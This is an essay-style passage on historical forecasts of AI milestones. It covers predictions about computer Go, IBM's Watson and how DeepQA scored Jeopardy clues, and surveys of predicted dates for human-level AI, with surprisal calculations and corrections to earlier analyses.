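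Brundage added that the old trend came from small teams with modest hardware. Zen, for instance, seems to have been the work of one programmer. Google supplied far more people and machines, and a forecaster should have allowed for the chance that somebody rich would take an interest. This is fair, but it makes the trend less useful for forecasting than it looks in hindsight, because the date then depends on a company's decision. A reader of the blog post on Go had noticed this in 2014, when he guessed ten more years but said the date was hard to predict because the research budget was so small.

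AlphaGo's quick progress from beating one professional to beating one of the best surprised even specialists. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved checkers, noted in January 2016 that Deep Blue and its predecessors began beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might need another year or two to beat a top player, and he would have bet on Lee Sedol in the March match. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance, so AlphaGo's victory carried one bit of surprise for her, as information theory measures it.

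### What the dates imply

The table compares the forecasts by showing the probability each one implied of a machine victory by March 2016. The formula for these probabilities treats each forecast as a median date and assumes a constant yearly chance of victory.

| Made in | Forecaster | Years ahead | Implied chance | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | 100 | 12% | 3.0 bits |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | about 10 | 44% | 1.2 bits |
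| 2011 | Yamashita | 4 | 56% | 0.8 bits |
| 2012 | Audience members who chose 90 years | 90 | 3% | 5.1 bits |
| 2012 | Audience members who chose 10 years | 10 | 23% | 2.1 bits |
| 2014 | Coulom | 10 | 13% | 2.9 bits |

Hut's and Coulom's forecasts did about equally well. Hut's sounds much worse, but it was tested over nearly nineteen years and Coulom's over only two. Each forecaster gave a machine victory by then one chance in eight, so neither made a serious error. The people who chose 90 years in 2012 did far worse than Hut, since they made nearly the same forecast fifteen years later, after programs had reached a strong amateur level.

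Hut's figure probably understates his surprise a little, because he said it might take even longer than a century. Coulom's could understate his by much more. He had built one of the best programs and watched it improve year by year, so he may have been extending a trend instead of waiting for a breakthrough. If his forecast was a bell curve centred on 2024 with a standard deviation of three years, he gave a victory by March 2016 a chance of about 0.4%, and the surprisal rises to 8 bits. His dislike of predictions suggests that he was less certain than that. Still, Coulom, who invented Monte Carlo tree search, may have been more surprised by AlphaGo than Hut, an astrophysicist who had said a hundred years.

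## Jeopardy: a milestone almost nobody had forecast

The first dated forecast of a machine win at *Jeopardy!* seems to be IBM's own, from the end of 2006, only four years before Watson won. For earlier decades, the indirect evidence is what researchers expected of machines in answering questions from a database, translating between languages and finding facts in a large collection of documents. These tasks all differ from the quiz in important ways.

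### What the quiz asks of a machine

A *Jeopardy!* board has 30 clues in six categories, and the clues can be about anything. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) analysed 20,000 past clues in *Building Watson*, the main technical account of the project. They looked in each clue for the word that tells a contestant what kind of thing to name, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling. They found 2,500 different kinds. The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, and about 12% of clues named no kind. Lists of presidents, countries and so on would therefore have covered too few clues, so the program had to find its own candidate answers for each one.

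Only 2–3% of Jeopardy clues are wordplay puzzles like the "Rhyme Time" clue "It's where Pele stores his ball", which calls for "soccer locker". Most of the rest ask for facts, even when the wording is playful, so anyone who judged the show's difficulty by its puns would have overestimated it. IBM and the producers also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, and clues that the host had to explain.

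A wrong answer costs the contestant the value of the clue. If p is the probability that an answer is right and v is the clue's value, buzzing in gains on average

pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v,

which is positive only when p is above one half. A contestant therefore needs a good estimate of p as well as a good answer. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of all clues right. The first can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and the second can't. If each answers only the half of the clues it is most confident about, the first is right 80% of the time and the second 40%. Over 100 clues of equal value, the first gets 40 right and 10 wrong, which leaves it 30 clues ahead. The second gets 20 right and 30 wrong and ends up 10 behind, although both started with the same answers.

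### Questions about moon rocks

One of the best-known question-answering programs of the 1970s was LUNAR. William Woods and his colleagues at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman built it for NASA so that geologists could ask questions in ordinary English about the chemical analyses of the Apollo moon rocks.

LUNAR worked in three steps, as Woods explained in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (1978). A grammar broke the question into phrases, a set of rules turned the phrases into a small program, and that program ran on the database. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing the database's codes for either. The system had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses.

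Geologists tried LUNAR at a lunar science conference in 1971 and asked it 111 questions, according to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*. It answered 78% correctly. It failed on another 12% because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and on only 10% because it couldn't parse or interpret the question. With the clerical errors corrected, it might have answered about 90%.

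LUNAR's test was much easier than a quiz, so its performance can't be compared directly with a quiz champion's. Every question had to be about the contents of the database, and the test left out comparisons, which LUNAR couldn't yet handle. Vice reports that it had much more trouble with questions from people who weren't geologists. Nobody put it to real operational use.

Woods acknowledged these limits, writing that his team had chosen the database because its structure was simple and that less restricted applications would need "much greater sophistication" in both language and inference. He thought the field was ready to make progress on pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the situation. (Someone who asks "Do you have the time?" usually wants to know the time.) He expected this to lead language researchers to work on plausible inference and problem solving, but he gave no dates,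 and practical work remained similar to LUNAR for some time. Three years later, Moore (1981), in *Practical Natural-Language Processing by Computer*, devoted most of a survey to a single application, querying databases in English.

### The box in the pen

Woods expected steady progress towards better understanding of language. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future. The central example in his paper, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

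His colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know an unlimited number of facts because they infer new ones as they need them. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. He granted that a machine might one day make such inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

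He also warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that a program that resolves 80% of the ambiguity in a text has done most of the work. The remaining 20% takes many times the effort, and the last few percent may be impossible to resolve.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't rule out a machine quiz champion. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his example occurred, and that a whole article might contain none. His conclusion required only that they occur sometimes, because a translator has to deal with every sentence, and even rare failures mean a person must check the output. A quiz contestant can stay silent when a clue is too hard. The winner of a typical *Jeopardy!* game answers fewer than half of the clues, so a machine can be hopeless at a large share of them and still win.

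An expert of the 1970s who accepted the argument might not have noticed this difference, and would probably have called a quiz machine impossible too. The argument was still taken seriously 35 years later, when Nirenburg (1995) reassessed it and thought that reading Bar-Hillel could still be "very instructive for today's scholars".

### Cyc and the first TREC test

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project, which adopted almost exactly the suggestion that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. His staff wrote down everyday knowledge by hand, as formal statements that a program could reason with. They hoped Cyc would one day have enough common sense to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. Someone who shared that hope in 1990 might well have expected a machine to become a quiz champion, but only by relying on a huge store of knowledge entered by hand.

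Watson worked mostly from ordinary text. It also used some ready-made databases, but Ferrucci and colleagues report that it could look up the answer directly in them for fewer than 2% of clues. The clues involved too many kinds of relation, expressed in too many ways, for a program to match them reliably to database entries.

The other approach of the 1990s was to search text directly. In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the first large-scale evaluation of programs that answered questions on any subject, as part of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The programs searched a large collection of documents that was guaranteed to contain the answers. According to NIST's *Overview*, the most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions. When a response could be as long as a paragraph, a program could do well enough by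 matching the words in the question, regardless of their order. Answers of at most 50 bytes, or a few words, required more sophisticated methods. A system from Xerox had the right short answer among its five guesses for 45% of the questions. Its developer, in NIST's *Proceedings*, called that quite respectable, "but with considerable room for improvement".

These results are the best proxy from either decade, because the programs answered questions on open subjects from text that nobody had specially prepared for them. The results made a quiz machine look possible in principle. But a *Jeopardy!* contestant gets one guess instead of five and has about three seconds to decide. In the TREC evaluations that IBM later entered, systems had a week to answer 500 questions, or about 20 minutes each. TREC also put little weight on how well a system estimated the chance that its answers were right.

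### How the IBM project began

The idea of a quiz machine came from IBM's executives. Ferrucci (2013) recalled that they had offered the project around the company for several years and that "most people didn't think it was possible." He was the only one willing to take it on. IBM wanted a challenge that would advance science and be useful to its customers, and it also wanted a successor to its chess machine. Ferrucci's (2010) slides, *Building Watson*, call the project "The Next Deep Blue".

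Ferrucci's group studied the idea at the end of 2006 and concluded that it could reach the goal in three to five years, because mechanical reasoning had advanced, enough computing power was now available and plenty of partly structured data existed. Senior executives approved the project, but the technical staff had doubts. Ferrucci had to persuade scientists one at a time, partly by telling them that even a failure would advance the field.

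The machine won in January 2011, just over four years after the study, so the forecast was very accurate. But there is a selection effect, because if the estimate had been twenty years, IBM would probably have dropped the idea and nobody would remember the forecast.

The evidence of doubt is weaker than it looks, because Ferrucci wrote about the doubts after his team had won, and they make the victory seem more impressive. He also says many of the scientists were more comfortable with small projects that led to papers. A researcher who gave the machine a 30% chance of winning could sensibly have refused to spend five years on it, and its win would have amounted to only 1.7 bits of surprise.

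In early 2008, specialists from outside IBM attended a workshop the company hosted for people with decades of experience in question answering. They described *Jeopardy!* as one of several "challenge problems" for the field, which suggests they thought it hard but worth attempting.

### The measured starting point

The team's first measurements make it hard to believe one participant's claim, in the 2014 forum discussion, that money had assured Watson's success. IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which four people had worked on for six years. It ranked among the top three to five systems at TREC, but it answered only about 33% of the questions there correctly.

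The team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to Jeopardy and tested it on 500 past clues. Its text collection contained the answers to more than 90% of them, but PIQUANT got only 13% right. On the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right 47% of the time, so it would have lost money even on those. A system from Carnegie Mellon University, with very little adaptation, got less than 15% of clues right.

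Funding did not solve the problem quickly. The team spent many months programming methods from the research literature, but Ferrucci and colleagues write that this had no significant effect. The team eventually replaced nearly everything, including how it measured progress, and adopted the design it called DeepQA only in the last quarter of 2007.

### One clue through DeepQA

DeepQA combined more than 100 techniques, and none of them had to be reliable on its own. Ferrucci and colleagues discuss clues such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974".

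The system first analyses the clue. It looks for the focus, the part that the answer would replace, which here is "He". It also looks for words that show what kind of answer to expect. This clue has only the pronoun, which suggests a man.

Next it searches its text collection and databases for candidate answers, and usually finds several hundred. The designers wanted the right answer to be among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. No later step can recover the right answer if this search misses it. For the pardon clue, the candidates include Nixon and presumably Ford. A quick check then cuts the list to about 100.

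The system now gathers evidence for each remaining candidate, for instance by rerunning the original search with the candidate's name added. One passage it finds is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs then score the evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving rarer words more weight. Another finds the longest similar sequence, such as the date. Neither can distinguish Nixon from Ford, because both names appear in the same passage. A third compares the grammatical and logical structure of the clue and the passage. The clue is about the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon.

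Finally, the system merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines each candidate's scores into a single confidence. It learns from old clues with known answers how much weight to give each score. In a simplified version, it adds up the weighted scores, subtracts a constant, and turns the total x into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The numbers in this example are invented.

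| Test | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in common | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Longest similar sequence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Logical structure | 6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total, minus 5 | | 2.1 | −2.7 |
| Confidence | | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The confidence of 0.89 is well above one half, so the machine should buzz in and answer "Nixon". In a real game, Watson's decision to buzz also depended on the scores and the clues remaining.

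The program can reach this answer without understanding pardons in anything like the way a person does. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that enough of the surrounding words would settle what a word means, and Bar-Hillel later criticised him for it. Weaver's suggestion was closer to what worked for quiz clues, because somebody has usually written the fact down in similar words. But word matching alone would have left Nixon and Ford tied. The program separated them by parsing the sentence, a method from the same line of research as LUNAR's parsing.

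Some clues needed more steps. Ferrucci describes one about a man who, on hearing that George Mallory's body had been found, said he still thought he was first. To answer Edmund Hillary, the system had to find the unstated link, Mount Everest. When an early version was asked what had come to an end in a *New York Times* headline of 1918 that deserved an exclamation point, it answered "a sentence" instead of World War I.

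### From 13% to champion level

The next table shows the precision of machines and people, meaning the share of attempted clues they get right. The last column gives right answers minus wrong ones per 100 clues on the board.

| Contestant | Share of clues answered | Precision | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers | 5% | 47% | −0.3 |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% | −74 |
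| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% | 28 |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% | 49 |
| Typical winner of a game | 40–50% | 85–95% | about 36 |
| Ken Jennings in his winning run | 62% | 92% | 52 |

The people in the table had to beat two rivals to the buzzer, whereas Watson took these tests alone, so the figures understate how many answers the people knew. Even with that advantage, the 2010 version hadn't quite reached Jennings's level. A few months before the match, it was winning 64% of its practice games against former contestants, so the team could hardly have been sure of success. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that it had to improve to compete with the very best.

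By then Jeopardy finally had a measured trend, as chess had since the 1970s. Watson's error rate when answering 70% of clues had halved from 30% to 15% in about two years. A forecaster with these figures could have predicted a close match in 2011, though the team also reported that progress was slowing as the remaining problems got harder. Hardly anyone outside the project could have extrapolated that trend in 2008.

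### How people reacted

The size of Watson's winning margin started an argument about the buzzer. Aaronson complained that nobody needed another demonstration that computers react faster than people, and said that delaying Watson by a tenth of a second might have made a better contest. According to one of his commenters, Ferrucci replied that people can hear the host and anticipate the end of the clue, which Watson could not. Aaronson's position is more convincing, at least on what the score means. All three contestants probably knew the answers to many of the same clues, so the final totals exaggerate how much better Watson was at answering questions.

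Aaronson also reported that people around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were impressed but suspected that IBM had built a highly tuned *Jeopardy!* machine rather than a general question-answering system. In 2010, IBM's team tried DeepQA on TREC questions. It answered 51% correctly without adaptation, and 67% after the team added components made for TREC and retrained it. The older systems built for TREC had scored below 50%. The suspicion was therefore too strong, though both tasks consist mostly of short factual questions.

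Aaronson's own forecast barely changed. He joked that Watson had cut his estimate of the time left before the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours, from 5,000 years to 4,000, and admitted he had made up both numbers. Another commenter wrote that the one professional AI researcher he knew called Watson "a giant step in a profoundly wrong and uninteresting research direction". Aaronson and the researcher both treated the win as impressive, but not as a sign that machines would soon match people in general.

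### Could IBM have done it in 1990?

One of Aaronson's commenters doubted that anyone could have built Watson in 2000, because the hardware of the time was too slow. He put Watson's hardware at 80 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations a second), compared with 4.9 for the fastest supercomputer of November 2000. Watson took about three seconds to answer a clue, so the older machine would have taken about 49 seconds.

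If the fastest computers doubled in speed every 14 months, as the top chess machines did, the best machine of 1990 ran at about 13 billion operations a second, roughly 6,200 times slower than Watson. It would have taken about five hours to answer a clue. This comparison is crude, since processing language isn't mainly arithmetic, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

A system that took five hours per clue would be too slow for a live game, but it could still be demonstrated in a laboratory. Watson was similarly slow at first. According to Welty, in *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, one clue could take two hours on a single processor core, and the team cut this to about two seconds by spreading the work over 3,000 cores.

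Developing the system would have been the larger obstacle in 1990. IBM's team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time each. That is about 11 million hours, enough to keep 2,500 cores busy for about half a year. At the speeds assumed here, the best computer of 2000 would have needed about eight years to run them, and the best computer of 1990 about 3,000 years. No single technique dominated, so most of the job was finding a good combination of techniques, and a team in 1990 could have tried only a tiny fraction of the combinations that IBM tried.

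The supply of digital text was a smaller obstacle. Electronic encyclopedias, dictionaries and news archives existed in 1990, and sources of these kinds made up much of what Watson used. But the team also added related passages from the web, which barely existed in 1990, and some of Watson's databases drew on Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Another of Aaronson's commenters thought Wikipedia was the main reason the task had become easier.

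Several of Watson's methods were decades old. One of its parsers dates from 1990, and its method for finding similar sequences from 1981. But a rich company that tried to build Watson in 1990 would almost certainly have failed, and one that tried in 2000 would have had a hard time. Aaronson concluded optimistically that if hardware had been the obstacle, the difficulty with language might have been a lack of computing power and memory rather than ignorance of how the brain works.

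### What earlier experts would have expected

A computer scientist of the 1970s who followed language research could have concluded from Woods's work that a quiz machine was possible, or from Bar-Hillel's argument that it wasn't. Neither gave any basis for a date, so we can't use them to calculate a surprisal for Watson's win in 2011. Watson's method would probably have somewhat surprised both camps. Woods expected progress to come from inference and a better treatment of context. Watson used some of each, but it won by collecting a great deal of weak evidence and learning how to weigh it.

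By the end of 1999, an expert who had seen the TREC results had little reason to doubt that a machine would eventually win. But in 2006 many of the technical staff at IBM, which had one of the best TREC systems, still doubted that the project would work, so probably few people had expected a win by 2011 earlier, when they knew even less. A researcher who had worked on TREC would have recognised Watson's basic approach. Watson relied so little on handwritten knowledge that it would have surprised someone who had put their faith in Cyc.

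The evidence for all of this is thin. LUNAR's users asked about one table of rocks, Bar-Hillel was writing about translation, and the TREC programs could guess five times. None of this work concerned a game in which a contestant can ignore the hardest clues. The closest thing to direct testimony from the 1990s is a comment on Aaronson's blog by a former student of AI. He wrote that he had thought of a *Jeopardy!* computer in the early 1990s and 2000s, and had built a system that worked on a narrower range of subjects, though not at the speed of the show. He posted this two days after the final broadcast, when hindsight bias would already have been a factor.

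## Predictions of human-level AI and what the collections show

Researchers who never mentioned Go or quizzes sometimes said when they expected human-level AI, a machine that does most or all intellectual work as well as people. These forecasts show how optimistic or cautious researchers were in each decade, but they don't always indicate when researchers expected machines to win at games. Anyone who expected human-level AI by 1985 presumably expected superb machine chess by about the same time, but someone who expected it in 2100 may have expected a computer chess champion in 1980 or in 2090.

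In 1965, the year of his essay on Go, I. J. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the century ended. He defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Those activities include Go, so Good was implicitly giving a machine better than even odds of beating the best Go players by 2000. By that forecast, AlphaGo was sixteen years late. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects this and many other early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

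Some of the first AI researchers thought that mastering chess was almost the same as reaching human-level AI. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote that these researchers had faith that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have got to the core of human thought. People who believed this would have predicted similar dates for both.

### The poll of 1972

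The best evidence from the 1970s is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Michie (1973) published the results in *Nature*, in the paper *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. One question was how many years it would take for a computing system to exhibit "intelligence at adult human level". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, says on its page *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

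| Years until human-level AI | Share of answers | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 | 42% | after 2022 |

Muehlhauser took these percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding, from *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973). In that paper, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues also described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

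The median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and notes that they seem to have had only five options, so someone who thought 35 years may have chosen 50. Spreading the 50-year answers evenly between 20 and 50 years gives a median of about 42 years, or 2014. Both medians are longer than the 30 to 40 years that Grace found in almost all later surveys. Computer scientists in 1972 were therefore no more optimistic than their successors, although they had seen far fewer years of failure.

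Under the constant-chance formula, the absence of human-level AI by 2012 amounts to 2 bits of surprise for a respondent who said it would take twenty years, and 0.8 bits for one who said fifty.

Respondents were also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. In June 1972, Michie, John McCarthy and eight others met at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity, according to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023).

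Michie did not give his own date for human-level AI. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine than a trip to the Moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Yet about a year after the article appeared, he doubled his bet that a program would beat David Levy by 1978. He was evidently far more confident about chess than about intelligence in general, so the distant dates in the poll don't show that the respondents were pessimistic about chess.

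### Two famous quotations

Early AI nevertheless has a reputation for wild optimism, partly because of two quotations. In the first, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon predicted in the same passage that people would keep many jobs. Simon based this prediction on comparative advantage. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at digging, a firm with only a few machines will use them for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people, even though the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds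 of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

This defence is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs after machines could do everything, so the rest of the passage is consistent with the bold claim. Simon himself distinguished what machines would be technologically able to do from what firms would find economical. In context, he was not predicting mass unemployment by 1980, but his claim about what machines could do was still far too optimistic.

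The second quotation is probably not genuine, or at least not accurate. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and often estimated fifteen years.

According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that the Stanford robot Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

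Minsky's denial deserves more weight than most retrospective claims because he made it immediately, before the deadline had passed and could embarrass him. His later account of what he believed is weaker evidence. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest printed version of McCarthy's remark that Muehlhauser found is from 1977 and gives "five to 500 years". But McCarthy had given Michie the same range in April 1972, so Minsky could plausibly have known the idea in 1970.

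Minsky was nevertheless an optimist. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that means by 1992 or 1997. The 1967 prediction is enough to show that a leading researcher of the 1960s was too optimistic, without relying on the *Life* article.

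### Optimists, doubters and the silence after 1973

Good gave more dates than any other early researcher Muehlhauser quotes. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away, compared with the 20 he had guessed in 1959.

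Other eminent people were unconvinced. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Most early AI publications don't mention the pace of progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it.

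He concludes that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now often exaggerate how strong it was. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier forecasts. McCarthy's views may have changed in this way. According to Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1972, McCarthy was saying it could take five years or five hundred.

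In the early 1980s AI became fashionable again and funding grew rapidly, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about expert systems. The best-known one configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. A company could profit from such programs without believing that a machine would soon think like a person. Senior researchers were uneasy even about this boom, and at a 1984 panel the moderator, Drew McDermott, warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI Winter", in which interest in the field would collapse.

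Muehlhauser describes these findings as impressions from an incomplete and unsystematic study. He thinks it quite possible that the early optimists would have convinced him if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the question and had mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky, but unlikely if he had spent more than 40 hours. He admits that he will never know how Dreyfus's critique reads to someone who doesn't know what happened next.

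### Ninety-five predictions with one date each

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, set out to count predictions instead of collecting quotations. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 said something about when a machine would match human cognitive performance. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of them to a single year, using these rules:

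- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the entry summarised the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

Reasonable rules like these can still distort what somebody meant. The first rule would turn McCarthy's "five to 500 years" into 252 years. But McCarthy was presumably thinking in multiples, which puts the middle of his range at 50 years, ten times five and a tenth of 500. Armstrong also had to decide case by case whether "within thirty years" meant a range with its midpoint at fifteen years or a date thirty years away.

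The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. They added that progress through "grind", meaning hard work and money, is much easier to forecast than progress that needs a new insight. These two points may explain why the later chess forecasts were so much better. Chess programmers saw new ratings every year, and by the 1980s their progress was mostly grind.

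Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about the dates. The first, the Maes–Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each expected death, about nine would have fallen that close. The law also implies that a thirty-year-old will predict a much longer wait than a seventy-year-old. In a later version of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time is −0.017, which is practically zero.

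The second theory, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the predictions better. Of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed. This comparison is weak because only fairly short forecasts could have failed by 2012, whereas a sixty-year forecast made in 1972, for example, would run until 2032.

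A constant forecast of twenty years can be rational. If AI depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely in every year, the median remaining wait is the same after ten years without one as it was at the start. Forecasters should still lengthen their estimates somewhat as the years go by, because a long wait is evidence that they overestimated the yearly chance.

### A misread column

The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise didn't help people predict human-level AI. Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the finding came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

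Grace noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. It had eight columns on how each predictor had reached a date, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Kaj Sotala suggested that "expert authority" must have been read as "this person is an expert".

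The label apparently covered predictions from experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons, and from non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. The other 33 predictions came from experts who gave a model or an argument, came from non-experts who hadn't relied on experts, or were unclear or merely restated earlier predictions. Both groups therefore included experts and non-experts.

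Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared at least once as an "expert" and at least once as a "non-expert", depending on whether they had given reasons for the prediction. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert, but Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was not. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful entries, so the column was a rough guide to expertise, but it was far too rough to show that expertise makes no difference.

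The correction removes the comparison between experts and non-experts. It doesn't affect the wide spread of dates or the test of the Maes–Garreau law, since neither depends on who counts as an expert. The later paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the claim that there is no visible difference between the two groups, so readers should use it with care.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again using four groups. The first consists of researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who explicitly aim to build human-level machines.

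| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but concluded that every group except "others" still tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The table suggests a stronger correction to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The joke fits AGI researchers and futurists quite well, but it fits other AI researchers badly, since nearly as many of them predicted dates more than 75 years ahead. Predictions differed by field of work, but that doesn't show which group was right.

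### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and some that the collectors seemed to have gathered in a biased way. It also removed large surveys, which the original list had treated as single predictions, and added some missing predictions. This left 65 entries.

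Counting a survey as one prediction matters most for the earliest years. According to Grace, the list contained only eleven predictions from before 1980 apart from Michie's poll, which had 63 respondents and seems to have been entered twice by accident. The original list therefore showed a handful of bold statements and only two entries for all of Michie's respondents.

The cleaning hardly changed the overall result. The median date stayed at 2030 and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two dates, the latest year by which a statement implies AI is still unlikely and the earliest year by which it implies AI is likely. Someone who says only that AI won't arrive by 2080 gets the first date but not the second. The medians of the two dates are 2033 and 2037.

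The cleaned list supports the pioneers' reputation for optimism. All six of its predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which had a one in 64 probability of happening by chance. Later predictors gave similar waiting times whether they wrote before or after 2000. The extreme optimism therefore seems limited to a few very early statements, which agrees with Muehlhauser's account.

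### Who publishes a date

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by author and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These add up to 46, or 71% of 65. (Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, which should presumably be 19.)

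The people who compiled the list may have found these groups through their own connections. They worked for MIRI, one of whose founders belonged to the circle of futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with friends in machine learning would have found a rather different set of predictions.

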